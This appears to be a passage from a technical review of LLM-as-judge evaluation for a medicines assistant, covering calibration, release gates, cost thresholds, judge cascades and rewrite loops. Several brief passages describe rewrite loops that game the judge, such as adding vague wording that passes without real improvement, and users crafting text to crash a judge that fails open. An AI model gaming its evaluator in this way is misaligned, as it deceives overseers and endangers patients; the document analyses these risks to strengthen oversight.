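| Tuned prediction-powered inference, separate calibration | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The judge could barely distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Fiedler measures this ability with Youden's *J* (sensitivity + specificity − 1), which was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. The correction divides any mismatch between the shared error rates and the real ones by *J*, so a weak judge magnifies the mismatch. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, produced the same reversal, with an estimate of −21.8 points. Separate calibration removed the confident wrong answer, but even the best method overestimated Gemma's advantage, and its interval did not contain the true value.

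Fiedler advises teams to estimate *J* for each version and treat a clear difference as a warning against sharing calibration data. Sharing can still be unsafe when no clear difference appears. On mathematics, the two models were almost equally accurate and the difference in *J* was compatible with zero. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and both intervals excluded a tie.

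The same problem can arise within a single test set. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) measured error rates on a full set, then used them to apply the correction to groups of items that were easier to judge than the set as a whole. Of the 35 corrected values, 30 exceeded 100%. A medicines team would risk the same result if it filled its calibration set with borderline drafts and then corrected the pass rate for ordinary ones.

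### AGO's four outcomes

Even a well-corrected pass rate leaves the team to decide what to do about missing results, serious single failures and small differences between versions. Zeloni and colleagues built AGO AI Quality Gate to put those decisions into explicit rules. It gives each test answer one of four outcomes, then combines them into an outcome for the version:

| Outcome | For one answer | For the whole version |
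|---|---|---|
| Block | A check that the team has set to "block", or one on a fixed critical list, fails | At least one answer is blocked |
| Not evaluable | No check produced a result | No answer could be evaluated |
| Manual review | Some other check that counts towards the decision fails | Nothing is blocked, but at least one answer needs review or could not be evaluated |
| Promote | No check that counts has failed | Every answer qualifies |

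The critical list includes leaked personal data, forbidden phrases and failure to retrieve a required source. Any of these blocks the answer regardless of the settings, so a team can't switch the checks off by mistake.

The rule that missing evidence never counts as a pass also covers unusable replies from the judge. If the judge returns text where the tool expects a number, or a score of 1.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, the tool marks the check as failed and sends the case to a person. Converting the bad reply to zero would make a software fault look like a terrible answer, and trimming 1.7 to 1 would turn it into a perfect score. If the medicines assistant's judge crashes on every long draft, those drafts stay in the calculation, so the crashes can't raise the pass rate.

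### The probability that a version is worse

AGO compares two versions by estimating

regression risk = P(*p_B* < *p_A* − *δ* | data)

where *p_A* is the old version's pass rate, *p_B* the new version's, and *δ* the smallest drop that matters, three points by default. The tool represents its uncertainty about each pass rate with a beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1. Starting from a flat curve, *k* passes in *n* cases give the distribution Beta(1 + *k*, 1 + *n* − *k*), which narrows as *n* grows. The tool does this separately for each category of question, combines the categories by weight, and draws many pairs of values for the two versions. The regression risk is the share of pairs in which the new version is worse by more than *δ*.

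By default, a risk of 0.8 or more blocks the version and a risk of 0.5 or more sends it to manual review. Suppose the old version passed 90 of 100 cases, all in one category. If the new version also passes 90, its risk is about 0.24 and the comparison supports promotion. If it passes 85, the risk is about 0.66 and it goes to review. If it passes 82, the risk is about 0.84 and it is blocked. The comparison can add a reason to hold a version back, but it can't override a blocking failure.

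The formula treats each case's outcome as correct. If the outcomes come from the medicines judge, a true drop of 4.6 points shows up as a three-point drop in the pass rate, so the gate allows larger true drops than its setting specifies. More test cases would make the pass rates more precise but would not correct this error. AGO uses a separate set of validation rules to protect against a poor judge.

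### Validating the judge before it can block a release

AGO requires a judge to be tested against human labels before its scores can influence decisions in a new domain. Two people label each case independently, then settle their disagreements. Thirty cases are enough for a rough check, but "decision-grade" validation needs at least 100. At least 30% of the cases must have the rarer label, and the set must include some borderline cases. The report gives both the agreement between the two people and the judge's agreement with the final labels.

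The judge starts in review-only mode. It can block a version only after its validation results meet minimum standards, including a limit on the width of the confidence interval. A change to the model, rubric or threshold cancels the validation. These rules are sensible, but a 100-case set with 30% bad cases has only 30 of them. In the earlier example, catching 21 of 30 meant that anywhere from 0.7% to 3.3% of passed drafts could be bad. A team making a strict safety claim needs more than the decision-grade minimum.

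Zeloni and colleagues tested how well two judges detect answers that the source documents do not support. They used RAGBench, a public collection of questions, source documents and answers. Their main measure was AUROC, the area under the ROC curve described earlier. Here it is the chance that a judge scores a supported answer above an unsupported one, and guessing gives 0.5.

As judges of the same 1,200 answers, GPT-4.1-nano scored 0.603 and GPT-4o scored 0.783. The problem was not visible in the weaker judge's replies, which were all correctly formatted and included plausible explanations.

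GPT-4o's results also varied between domains, from 0.620 on legal contracts to 0.883 on the ExpertQA collection. It scored 0.665 on PubMedQA, which covers biomedical research. With only 100 answers per domain, some of the variation is due to chance. The reference labels also came from language models calibrated against human annotations, so they may contain errors. Both judges are old, and current models may well do better, but a good overall average would still not show how a judge performs on medicine leaflets.

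AUROC measures how well a judge ranks answers, so it also can't show whether the pass mark is in the right place. On one RAGBench collection, GPT-4o ranked answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.800, but at AGO's pass mark of 0.8 its verdicts had a correlation of only 0.17 with the labels. The medicines team should therefore measure sensitivity and specificity at the pass mark it will use.

### How often the gate promoted a worse version

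Zeloni and colleagues tested the statistical comparison on synthetic pass-or-fail results for an old and a new version, with 20 to 200 cases each. The old version had pass probabilities of 80% to 90%, depending on the category. The new version's probabilities were five points lower, the same, or five points higher. A "naive" gate promoted the new version if its observed pass rate was no more than three points below the old version's. AGO used a strict profile that sent versions to review at a risk of 0.4 instead of 0.5. They ran each combination 1,000 times.

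| Cases per version | Worse version promoted: naive | Worse version promoted: AGO | Unchanged version held back: naive | Unchanged version held back: AGO | Better version promoted: AGO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 41.8% | 33.0% | 40.3% | 48.6% | 71.5% |
| 30 | 37.4% | 35.1% | 43.7% | 47.3% | 78.9% |
| 50 | 38.1% | 34.5% | 32.1% | 39.3% | 85.1% |
| 100 | 38.4% | 29.9% | 23.4% | 30.0% | 95.9% |
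| 200 | 29.3% | 22.2% | 17.9% | 23.8% | 99.4% |

Across the five sizes, AGO promoted 22.2% to 35.1% of the worse versions, compared with 29.3% to 41.8% for the naive gate. But it also raised more false alarms, with 24% to 49% of unchanged versions blocked or sent to review. Even with 200 cases, AGO promoted more than one in five of the versions that had become five points worse.

The improvement comes almost entirely from the stricter review threshold. At the default threshold of 0.5, AGO promoted 29.8% to 43.9% of the worse versions, which can match or exceed the naive gate's rate. This is expected, because the regression risk stays below 0.5 roughly when the estimated drop is less than *δ*, which is the naive rule. The simulation also estimated each risk from only 121 random draws, so an estimate near a threshold could be several points off.

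The main obstacle is the small number of cases. With 200 cases per version, chance moves the difference between two pass rates by about 3.6 points in a typical run, so a true drop of five points often looks like three or less. Under the same assumptions, the strict profile would need about 1,300 cases per version to reduce unsafe promotions to 5%, but Zeloni and colleagues' clients typically have tens to a few hundred.

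The simulation tested only the statistical comparison. Under the full rules, a single answer that fails to qualify sends the whole version to a person or blocks it, so almost none of the simulated versions would have been released automatically. That is safer, but it leaves most of the decisions to reviewers. The simulation also assumed that every pass-or-fail result was correct, so it did not test how a weak judge would affect the gate. A team can reasonably use such a gate to stop a version that has become much worse, but a "promote" result from a few hundred cases is weak evidence that a version has not become slightly worse.

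### Release gates and the failures an average hides

The gate that Maiorano tested on a marketing assistant uses fixed thresholds rather than a calculated regression risk, and rejects a build that falls below 70% of any threshold. It rejected two builds, both because of the check for cited sources, and would have promoted them without that check. This is evidence that an overall success rate can miss a serious fault. But the analysis used the gate's own measurements, so it can't show how many milder regressions the gate missed. The set of test scenarios also grew from 59 to 133 during the study, so a change in the pass rate could reflect harder tests as well as a change in the system.

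Maiorano also compared the gate with a model judge on 60 cases, and their verdicts barely agreed (kappa 0.13). The gate counted slow responses and requests sent to the wrong component, which the judge could not detect from the text. The judge found content problems that the gate's structural checks missed. A team that replaced one with the other to save money would miss a class of faults.

An average can also stay the same when a new version fixes some answers and breaks others. *AgentDevel* (2026) therefore bases its release decision on individual cases that change from pass to fail. If a new version of a medicines assistant gains ten points for clarity but loses ten for dropping kidney warnings, its total score is unchanged, but a list of the changed cases shows the lost warnings.

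The judge's mistakes will put some acceptable answers on that list. If both versions answer 200 questions acceptably, and the judge wrongly fails 5% of acceptable answers at random, about nine or ten will appear to change from pass to fail. A pharmacist can read all of those before the team decides on the release.

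## Can a score decide whether an answer is released, escalated or replaced?

A score can determine what happens to a draft only after somebody has set a threshold, and the right threshold depends on consequences that the evaluator doesn't measure. The operator has to weigh the harm of releasing a draft without its kidney warning against the cost of having a pharmacist read it.

### The cost of a bad release and the cost of a review

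Let *p* be the probability that a draft is bad, *L* the cost of releasing a bad draft, and *R* the cost of a review. Releasing the draft has an expected cost of *p* × *L*. Reviewing it costs *R*, if we assume that the pharmacist always reaches the right decision. The operator should therefore send the draft to review when

*p* × *L* > *R*, or equivalently *p* > *R* / *L*

Suppose a review counts as a loss of 4 and a bad release as a loss of 100, in whatever unit the operator uses. The cut-off is then 4 / 100, or 4%. Based on the medicines judge's error rates, we estimated earlier that about 1.5% of the drafts it passes are bad. Releasing a passed draft therefore has an expected loss of 1.5, which is less than the loss from a review, so the operator should release it. If a bad release counts as a loss of 300, the cut-off falls to about 1.3% and the expected loss rises to 4.5, so even passed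 drafts need review.

By the same rule, preventing a bad release is worth 25 reviews if the release would cost 100, and 75 reviews if it would cost 300. A pharmacist who reads the passed drafts will find a bad one about every 66 drafts, so the reviews are worthwhile at a cost of 300 but not at 100.

The 1.5% is uncertain, and the true figure could plausibly lie between 0.7% and 3.3%. At a cost of 100, that doesn't matter, because the whole range is below the 4% cut-off. At 300, the range includes the cut-off, so the team should label more bad drafts before it commits to reviewing everything. Reviewers' mistakes raise the cut-off, because each review then prevents less harm. If the pharmacist catches only 90% of bad drafts, the 4% cut-off rises to 4.4%.

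Some faults do more harm than others, so the operator should estimate the probability of each serious fault separately. On a scale of harm, a missing link to the leaflet might count as 1 and a missing kidney warning as 300.

### Replacing a draft has a cost too

A fallback protects the user from a bad draft, but it also withholds the draft when it is good. If withholding a good draft costs *W*, the expected cost of a fallback is (1 − *p*) × *W*. With *W* at 10, a bad release at 100 and a review at 4, the costs are:

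| Draft | Release | Review | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed by the judge (1.5% bad) | 1.5 | 4 | 9.9 |
| Failed by the judge (40% bad) | 40 | 4 | 6 |

The operator should release drafts that pass and have a pharmacist review those that fail. With these costs, a fallback is cheaper than a review only when a draft is more than 60% likely to be bad. At night, when no pharmacist is available, the operator can only release the draft or use the fallback, and the fallback is cheaper when the draft is more than 9.1% likely to be bad. Failed drafts are well above that threshold, so the operator should replace them.

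*W* depends on the fallback. A bare refusal leaves the user with nothing, whereas a fixed message could give the leaflet's main warnings and a pharmacist's phone number. If the better message halved *W* to 5, replacing a failed draft would cost 3, which is less than a review. A pharmacist can approve a fixed message once for every later use, but each answer from a second model needs its own check because it may also be bad. One fixed message won't suit every question, because a user who reports an overdose needs emergency advice immediately.

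### More drafts than reviewers

The rule may call for more reviews than the pharmacists can carry out. In that case, the operator has to rank the drafts. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, propose ranking answers by

review value = (risk × repairability × impact) / cost of review

The experiment compared ranking by review value with ranking by risk alone on 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims, half of which had been made wrong on purpose. With time to review 144 answers, both rankings found about 40% of the wrong ones, the most that 144 reviews could find. But ranking by review value selected about 102 wrong answers that could be corrected from the source documents, compared with 43 for ranking by risk.

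That ranking suits a reviewer whose only option is to correct an answer, but it left more of the serious errors unreviewed because these were often hard to repair. In one run, none of the 60 answers that overstated the scope of a claim went to review. A pharmacist can block a draft without knowing how to fix it, so the medicines team would do better to rank drafts by risk and impact and ignore repairability. The researchers set the error types and repairability scores themselves, and they did not measure how human reviewers performed.

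### A score of 0.8 is not an 80% probability

The cost rule requires the probability that an answer is unacceptable, which a rubric score does not measure. For example, the draft that lacked only its kidney warning scored 0.8, but it was certainly unacceptable.

A judge asked for a probability can still be overconfident. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) compared a judge's probabilities with the outcomes of 490 comparisons between two answers. Where the judge gave the first answer an average probability of 0.88, that answer won 76% of the time. Probabilities calculated from the judge's choice of words were less accurate, averaging 0.98 where the first answer won only 61% of the time.

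Calibration replaces the judge's score with the proportion of drafts with that score that people find acceptable. The simplest method is to group labelled drafts by score and count how many in each group are acceptable. If pharmacists accept 30 of 50 drafts that score about 0.8, a new draft with that score has a 60% chance of being acceptable.

When groups are small, the acceptance rate can be higher at a score of 0.7 than at 0.8. Isotonic regression removes these reversals by merging neighbouring groups until the rate never falls as the score rises. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) used it to calibrate each judge separately for each collection of texts, since some judges are consistently harsher than people. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) matches ranks instead, so a score higher than 90% of the judge's scores becomes the rating higher than 90% of the human ratings. This puts the judge's scores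 on the human scale, but a human rating of four out of five is not a probability either, so it would still have to be converted into one before the cost rule could be applied.

A calibration fitted on one task may be wrong for another. Temperature scaling, a common calibration method, uses a single number to make all of a judge's probabilities more or less extreme. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) fitted that number for the same judge on three tasks in *JEV-as-a-Judge*. Their three values would change a stated confidence of 0.90 to 0.97, 0.74 or 0.62. On new items, the adjustment improved the probabilities for one task and made them worse for the other two.

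Low cut-offs also require many labels. If pharmacists find no bad drafts among *n* drafts in a score group, the group's true rate of bad drafts could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 4% therefore takes about 75 labels with no bad drafts, and showing that it is below 1.3% takes about 225.

The labels can be worth the expense. Suppose a bad release costs 300, a review costs 4, and the judge passes 9,200 drafts, 139 of them bad. Reviewing all of them costs 36,800 and prevents losses of 41,700, a net saving of 4,900. Now suppose a calibrated score shows that 99 of the bad drafts are among the 1,200 lowest-scoring passes. Reviewing only those 1,200 costs 4,800 and prevents losses of 29,700, a net saving of 24,900.

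A team can also use its labels to set a threshold directly. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) chooses one so that, with high confidence, the error rate among the judge's verdicts stays below a chosen limit. When the judge is uncertain, it searches the web for evidence, and if it is still uncertain, it gives no verdict. The limit covers false passes and false fails together, so the error rate among released drafts can be higher. For example, if a judge gives 1,000 verdicts, passes 200 drafts and makes 20 errors, all false passes, 2% of its verdicts are wrong but 10% of the released drafts are bad.

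### JEV: accept when confident, escalate when unsure

Li and colleagues tested whether a cheap judge can decide the easy cases and pass the rest to an expensive one. The cheap judge is JEV, a service from the company TypeSafe that returns a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no explanation. Their system, called a cascade, works as follows:

1. JEV judges the item. If the task is to choose between two answers, it sees them in both orders and the system averages the probabilities.
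2. If the larger probability reaches a threshold, JEV's verdict stands.
3. If it doesn't, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, judges the item without seeing JEV's verdict, and its decision is final.

JEV cost about 4 cents per 1,000 judgements and GPT-6 about $12. With a threshold of 0.9, JEV would escalate 23% of 4,850 items from public benchmarks. The two judges were about equally accurate on the items JEV would keep (94.7% for JEV and 94.4% for GPT-6), but GPT-6 was more accurate on the escalated items (75.0%, compared with 67.7% for JEV).

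The cascade mostly escalates items whose verdict the judge has to work out. At the same threshold, it would escalate 17% of the items where the judge checks whether a supplied text supports an answer, but 65% of the pairs in JudgeBench, which test knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. The criterion "Includes every required warning" is more like the supplied-text items, because the judge can compare the draft with the leaflet.

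A stricter threshold sends more items to GPT-6 and loses less accuracy:

| Task | Threshold | Share escalated | Accuracy compared with GPT-6 alone | Cost compared with GPT-6 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (ordinary preferences) | 0.90 | 25% | +1.3 points | 27% |
| JudgeBench (GPT-4o's answers) | 0.90 | 65% | −0.7 | 67% |
| PPE (correctness of answers) | 0.90 | 59% | −0.3 | 60% |
| PPE | 0.95 | 68% | 0.0 | 69% |
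| JudgeBench (Claude's answers) | 0.90 | 63% | −1.2 | 66% |
| JudgeBench (Claude's answers) | 0.99 | 89% | 0.0 | 91% |

The cascade can be more accurate than GPT-6 alone because the two judges make some different mistakes. The rows with thresholds of 0.95 and 0.99 come from a live test on 570 new pairs, with the thresholds fixed in advance. Overall, the cascade escalated 74% of those pairs, matched GPT-6's accuracy of 90.2% and cost a quarter less. Lowering the threshold to 0.8 would have cut the cost to 44% of GPT-6's but reduced accuracy by three percentage points.

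No single threshold suits every task, so Li and colleagues recommend choosing one with about 100 labelled items from the task itself. The obvious method is to pick the cheapest threshold that loses no more than two points on those items. In simulations, this lost more than two points on other items 40% to 50% of the time. The researchers therefore require the pessimistic end of the estimate to stay within two points as well:

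average difference − 1.645 × standard deviation / √*n* ≥ −0.02

The difference for each item is 1 if only the cascade is right, −1 if only GPT-6 is right, and 0 otherwise. With 96 labels, this stricter rule exceeded the two-point limit in about 5% of simulations.

A two-point limit on lost accuracy counts a false pass and a false fail equally, so it doesn't account for any difference in their consequences. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the consequences of each kind of error, if known, would determine the threshold, but they didn't test thresholds set this way. They also didn't test specialised professional fields or escalation to a person. The medicines team could use the same procedure with a pharmacist as the second stage, as long as it weighted each false pass by the severity of its consequences.

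### Confident mistakes stay below the reviewer's notice

A cascade can't correct a mistake that the first judge makes confidently, because it never escalates the item. JEV made more such mistakes when the wrong answer was written more elaborately than the right one. At confidence between 0.90 and 0.95, it was wrong on 26 of 151 such pairs (17%), compared with 7 of 136 pairs (5%) in which both answers had the same style. On general prose with no reference text to check against, JEV agreed with 53.5% of the human labels although its average confidence was 0.91, and no confidence threshold could have separated its correct verdicts from its wrong ones.

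Asking a second model to check a judge's confident verdicts may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared JEV with three low-priced language models on 5,003 decisions about rubric criteria. When JEV was confidently wrong, the other models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. Starting with JEV and escalating to one of these models beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points, even with thresholds chosen in hindsight.

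The two studies are compatible. Li and colleagues show that a cascade can keep most of an expensive judge's accuracy at a lower price, while Rao and Callison-Burch show that it adds little accuracy beyond that. Some of the shared "errors" may also come from human raters following conventions that the rubric didn't state. Whether or not they do, the shared errors are another reason for pharmacists to read a sample of the drafts the judge passes.

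### GOVLLM and disagreement as a signal

Disagreement between judges is another possible reason to send an answer to a person. Dussert (2026), in *Who judges the judges?*, builds this idea into GOVLLM, free software that scores chatbot answers on criteria such as transparency and data privacy, drawn from European law and French official guidance. GOVLLM uses the accumulated scores to choose which model will answer later requests (routing). It excludes any model that scores below the minimum on any criterion, much as failing a required criterion excludes a draft.

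To test the judges, Dussert labelled 49 answers, each with four yes-or-no questions about one of five criteria. Four small models that can run on a laptop then answered the same questions in three different orders. On average, their agreement with Dussert's labels was:

| Judge | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 69.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 66.3% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 60.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 51.5% |

Mistral 7B did hardly better than guessing, which would give about 50%, although its explanations usually matched its scores. Changing the order of the questions lowered Phi-4-mini's agreement on data privacy from 77.5% to 52.5%. Gemma's agreement on transparency also fell by 25 points, but its agreement on three other criteria rose by 10 to 14 points. The size of these effects is very uncertain because each criterion had at most ten cases and each order was run only once. One person wrote both the questions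 and the labels, without checking them against other experts.

These judges are too weak to support fine distinctions between models. On a separate set of 48 prompts, the four models' average compliance scores as chatbots ranged only from 0.913 to 0.928. Choosing the highest-scoring model could easily mean choosing the one whose style happened to suit the judges. Assigning each criterion to its best judge raised agreement to 72.6%, but Dussert chose those judges and measured the improvement on the same 49 cases, so the gain is probably overstated.

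Dussert proposes measuring how much the judges' scores for an answer vary and sending the answer to a person when the variation exceeds a limit. Dussert argues that a vote hides disagreement, which may show that the law is unclear and that a person should decide. This is plausible for questions on which pharmacists also differ, such as whether a vague kidney warning is sufficient. But judges can also disagree because one of them is wrong. In one case, Phi-4-mini gave an answer 0 and Qwen3 gave it 1. With agreement rates of 51.5% to 69.1%, many disagreements are probably due to such errors.

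Judges can also agree and all be wrong, as Kohli's panel of nine showed. In *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a study of financial language models, two judges, DeepSeek and Claude Sonnet 5, disagreed on 252 of 3,000 answers, or 8.4%. A researcher labelled all of those and a sample of the others without seeing the verdicts. DeepSeek was wrong on about two-fifths of the disagreements and about 8.6% of answers overall. These figures imply that about 60% of its errors were in answers on which the two judges agreed. Reviewing every disagreement would have found many errors with few reviews, but it would have missed most of DeepSeek's errors.

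Some systems send disagreements to another model instead of a human reviewer. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) uses three judges, and uses GPT-6 Astra to settle any label on which they differ. This avoids the cost of a reviewer, but the deciding model may make the same mistakes as the judges.

Dussert did not test whether the answers with the most disagreement were the ones that experts found unclear, or whether human decisions on them improved compliance. The benefits of routing by score and of monitoring for gradual decline also remain untested on real use. In normal operation, GOVLLM assigns each criterion to a single judge, so there is no disagreement to measure. It compares several judges only in a separate testing module.

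The medicines team could treat disagreement as one more score to calibrate. If pharmacists find that 20% of the drafts with split votes are bad, all drafts with split votes go to review under the cost rule. The team would still have to measure the share of bad drafts among the unanimous passes and compare it with the same cut-off before releasing them.

### When the verdict is late, malformed or missing

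A score can stop an answer only if it arrives before the user sees the answer. GOVLLM sends the answer to the user first and scores it afterwards, so its scores can affect which model handles later requests but can't stop a bad answer from reaching the user. To block bad answers, the medicines assistant would have to hold each draft until the judge had scored it.

That delay is short when the judge is a model. In Li and colleagues' live test, a typical pair took 0.16 seconds when JEV's verdict stood and 2.2 seconds when the pair went to GPT-6. A pharmacist might take an hour, and that wait adds to the cost of review. If it raises the cost of reviewing a failed draft from 4 to 7, review costs more than a fallback, which costs 6. The operator could then send the fixed message at once and have a pharmacist follow up later.

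Judges also return replies that a program can't use. In Li and colleagues' main comparison, JEV returned a valid reply to all 5,172 requests, but 1.5% of the requests to GPT-OSS 120B and 3.4% of those to Qwen3.6 failed or produced invalid output. *Operationalising Multi-Dimensional Evaluation for Conversational Agents* (Kumar M, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes a retailer's system that scores about 50,000 chatbot records a day. When the judge's reply has missing fields, impossible scores or broken formatting, the system retries only that record, up to three times. No customer has to wait because the system scores past conversations, but a live assistant needs a time limit as well as a retry limit. It should retry the judge only when a reply is unusable, because retrying after a valid failing score gives a bad draft another chance to pass.

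If the retries fail, the operator has no verdict. If the system then releases the draft, it fails open. If it withholds the draft, it fails closed. AGO's rule that missing evidence never counts as a pass is a way of failing closed. GOVLLM normally adds an instruction about the applicable rules to each request, but it fails open when the database that holds those rules is unavailable, because the chatbot then answers without the instruction. Dussert calls this "fail-silent".

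The cost rule can settle this choice too. Without a verdict, the best estimate of the risk is the share of all drafts that are bad, which was about 4.6% for the medicines assistant. If a bad release costs 100, releasing an unchecked draft costs 4.6 on average, reviewing it costs 4 and replacing it costs 9.5. Review is therefore slightly better than release, but if no pharmacist is available, failing open (releasing the draft) has a lower expected cost than failing closed (replacing it). If a bad release costs 300, releasing the draft costs 13.9 on average, so the operator should fail closed.

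That calculation assumes that the judge fails on ordinary drafts. If it crashes more often on long or unusual ones, the risk among the unchecked drafts may be well above 4.6%. Gemma returned free text instead of yes-or-no answers on two of GOVLLM's test cases, but only when the questions were in one order, so failures may not be random. Failing open also gives a malicious user a reason to look for text that crashes the judge. For a missing kidney warning, failing closed is the safer default until pharmacists have labelled enough of the unchecked drafts to estimate how many are bad.

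## Does rewriting a low-scored answer make it better?

Reviewing a failed draft takes a pharmacist's time, and replacing it with a fixed message may withhold a good answer. An operator can try to avoid both problems by having a model rewrite the draft. Rewriting often helps when the draft has a specific fault, such as a missing kidney warning. But it can also make a good answer worse, or produce an answer that passes the judge without being any better.

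### The loop and three measures of success

The usual loop has five steps:

1. The judge scores the draft against the rubric.
2. If the draft fails, the judge writes a criticism, such as "The answer doesn't tell people with kidney disease not to take Medicine A".
3. A model, often the one that wrote the draft, rewrites it in response.
4. The judge scores the new version.
5. The loop stops when a version passes or the operator's limit on attempts runs out.

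People report three different results as an improvement:

| Result | What it shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The same judge gives a higher score | The new version suits that judge better | The model rewrote the draft to satisfy this judge, so it may have exploited the judge's mistakes |
| An independent judge gives a higher score | The gain isn't peculiar to one judge | Judges share many mistakes |
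| People prefer the new version without knowing which is which | Readers find it better | They may overlook an invented fact |

### Three chances to pass

The medicines judge passes 30% of bad drafts. Suppose it scores three versions of an answer, and all three lack the kidney warning. If its errors are independent, the probability that at least one version passes is

1 − 0.7³ = 0.657

or about 66%. The answer hasn't improved, but the extra attempts have more than doubled its chance of release. If the judge errs the same way on every version, the figure stays at 30%, because an answer that fails once will fail every time.

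Real judges probably fall between these extremes, but a rewrite can also make the judge's task harder. A model told that the judge checks for a kidney warning may add "Take care with Medicine A if you have kidney disease". A pharmacist would reject that wording, but the judge is more likely to pass it than a draft that never mentions kidneys.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied the same problem in programming, where a model can generate new programs until one passes a set of tests. If the tests sometimes pass a faulty program, more attempts can't reduce the probability of a false pass, so extra computing power can't raise accuracy above a certain limit. When the researchers counted the harm from false passes, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

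Drafts that reach the rewriting stage are also worse than average. In the earlier example of 10,000 drafts, the judge failed 800, of which 323 were bad. Suppose each rewrite repairs half of the remaining bad drafts and spoils none, and the judge's errors stay independent:

| Version | Drafts judged | Drafts passed | Bad drafts among those passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 10,000 | 9,200 | 139 (1.5%) |
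| First rewrite | 800 | 655 | 48 (7.4%) |
| Second rewrite | 145 | 101 | 17 (17%) |
| Third rewrite | 44 | 29 | 6 (21%) |

The three rewrites release about 714 more good answers, but also 71 more bad ones. A draft that passes after one rewrite is five times as likely to be bad as one that passes first time. A pass after rewriting is therefore weaker evidence that an answer is good, even though the judge, rubric and pass mark are the same.

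Under the earlier cost rule, a pharmacist should review drafts if more than 4% of them are bad, so a pharmacist should read the rewritten drafts that pass. At night, when the only alternative is a fixed message, the cut-off is 9.1%, so the operator could release drafts that pass after one rewrite but not those that need two. These conclusions depend on the repair rate. If the first rewrite repaired more than about 71% of the bad drafts, fewer than 4% of the drafts that pass after it would be bad. To measure the actual share, pharmacists need to label a separate sample of drafts that passed after rewriting.

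### Criticism that specifies an edit

In *CriticGen*, Du, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained small models to give criticism that a rewriter can act on. One model writes a rubric for each question-answer pair, with about eight items on average. For each item, a second model gives a score from 0 to 5, a reason, a suggested edit and a rewritten answer. The suggested edit must be specific, such as adding a missing step before the conclusion.

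The researchers tested the system on reasoning questions, many of them mathematical. GPT-5 scored each answer before and after the rewrite and rated 73.2% as better, 20.1% as unchanged and 6.7% as worse. The untrained version of the same small model improved 69.5% and made 10.8% worse.

The reasons and suggestions seem to matter. In a test with another small model, 73.5% of answers improved with both. The rate fell to 60.5% without reasons, 61.6% without suggestions, and 62.4% when the model learned only to rewrite.

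This is weaker evidence than a fully independent judge would provide, because GPT-5 also wrote the rubrics, criticisms and rewrites in the training data. Some of the gain may come from learning to produce answers that GPT-5 scores highly. GPT-5 also scored each rewrite only on the rubric item that prompted it, so it could have missed problems the rewrite introduced elsewhere. If a rewrite added the kidney warning but also changed the dose from six tablets to eight, the score would still rise because it covered only the warning. People rated the quality of the rubrics but not the rewritten answers.

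### An improvement that people confirmed

Ling, Admassu and Rosenthal (2026), in *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement*, asked people about the rewritten answers. At Microsoft, they collected 3,853 critiques of AI-written company briefings from 411 finance professionals. A language model then revised the briefings in two ways, one using the written critiques and the other using only the experts' votes for the best of three answers.

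Another 100 professionals compared the original and both revisions for 50 questions, without knowing which was which. Both revisions scored significantly higher than the original, even though experts had earlier preferred that original to two other answers. Most of the gain came from the weaker originals. Revisions based on critiques added more relevant financial content, while those based on votes removed irrelevant material more effectively.

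This is good evidence that a model can turn useful criticism into an answer that professionals prefer. It doesn't show that an automated loop would do the same, because people supplied the critiques and votes. The study also recruited participants to judge usefulness and communication more than technical correctness, so they could have missed an error that was stated confidently.

### When rewriting damages a good answer

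Kim (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, tested a fully automated loop of scoring and rewriting. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite converted pictures of tables into HTML, the code used for web pages. The same model then scored the result, listed errors and rewrote it, repeating these steps for a total of seven rounds. Kim measured each version's similarity to the correct table on a scale from 0 to 1, but the loop had no access to the correct tables.

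| Change from first to last version | Financial tables (476) | Tables from mixed documents (272) |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in similarity | −0.020 | +0.002 (not significant) |
| Tables that improved | 23.9% | 20.6% |
| Tables that got worse | 41.6% | 25.7% |
| Tables that lost more than 0.10 | 11.8% | 4.4% |

The average for the mixed documents hardly moved, but almost half of the individual tables changed for better or worse.

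Kim also tested whether the judge's scores could be used to identify the rewrites worth keeping. On the financial tables, no rule based on scores did better than always keeping the first version. A rule that required a rewrite to score at least 60 points higher, out of 100, did no harm, but only because it accepted no rewrites. On the mixed documents, a 20-point margin captured 44.5% of the possible gain. Kim chose that margin after seeing the results, so it may not work as well on new tables.

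The damage came mainly from the model rewriting parts that were already correct, not from bad criticism. In a comparison on 99 financial tables, the average loss was the same when the model received only a general instruction to improve its work. In a separate test without criticism, telling the model to preserve the table's structure unless the picture clearly showed an error reduced severe losses from 3.6% to 0.8% of financial tables, but didn't raise average quality.

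Some of the measured damage reflects different formatting conventions, and no one checked whether people found the tables less useful. The result also depends on which model writes the first version. In a smaller test of other models, the loop raised similarity by about 0.09 for a model whose first attempts were poor and lowered it by about 0.06 for a model whose first attempts were good.

### A missing warning is the best case

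Results from Ling and colleagues and from Kim suggest that rewriting helps most when the first version is weak. Du and colleagues' results suggest that it also helps to give the rewriter a reason and a specific edit. A missing kidney warning meets all these conditions. The criterion identifies the omission, the leaflet contains the missing information, and a pharmacist can quickly check the new sentence.

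A program can also compare the two versions and flag any change outside the new sentence. If pharmacists have approved a standard warning, the program can insert it without having a model rewrite the answer. A criticism such as "make the answer clearer" allows none of these checks, and it can lead the model to change sentences that were already correct.

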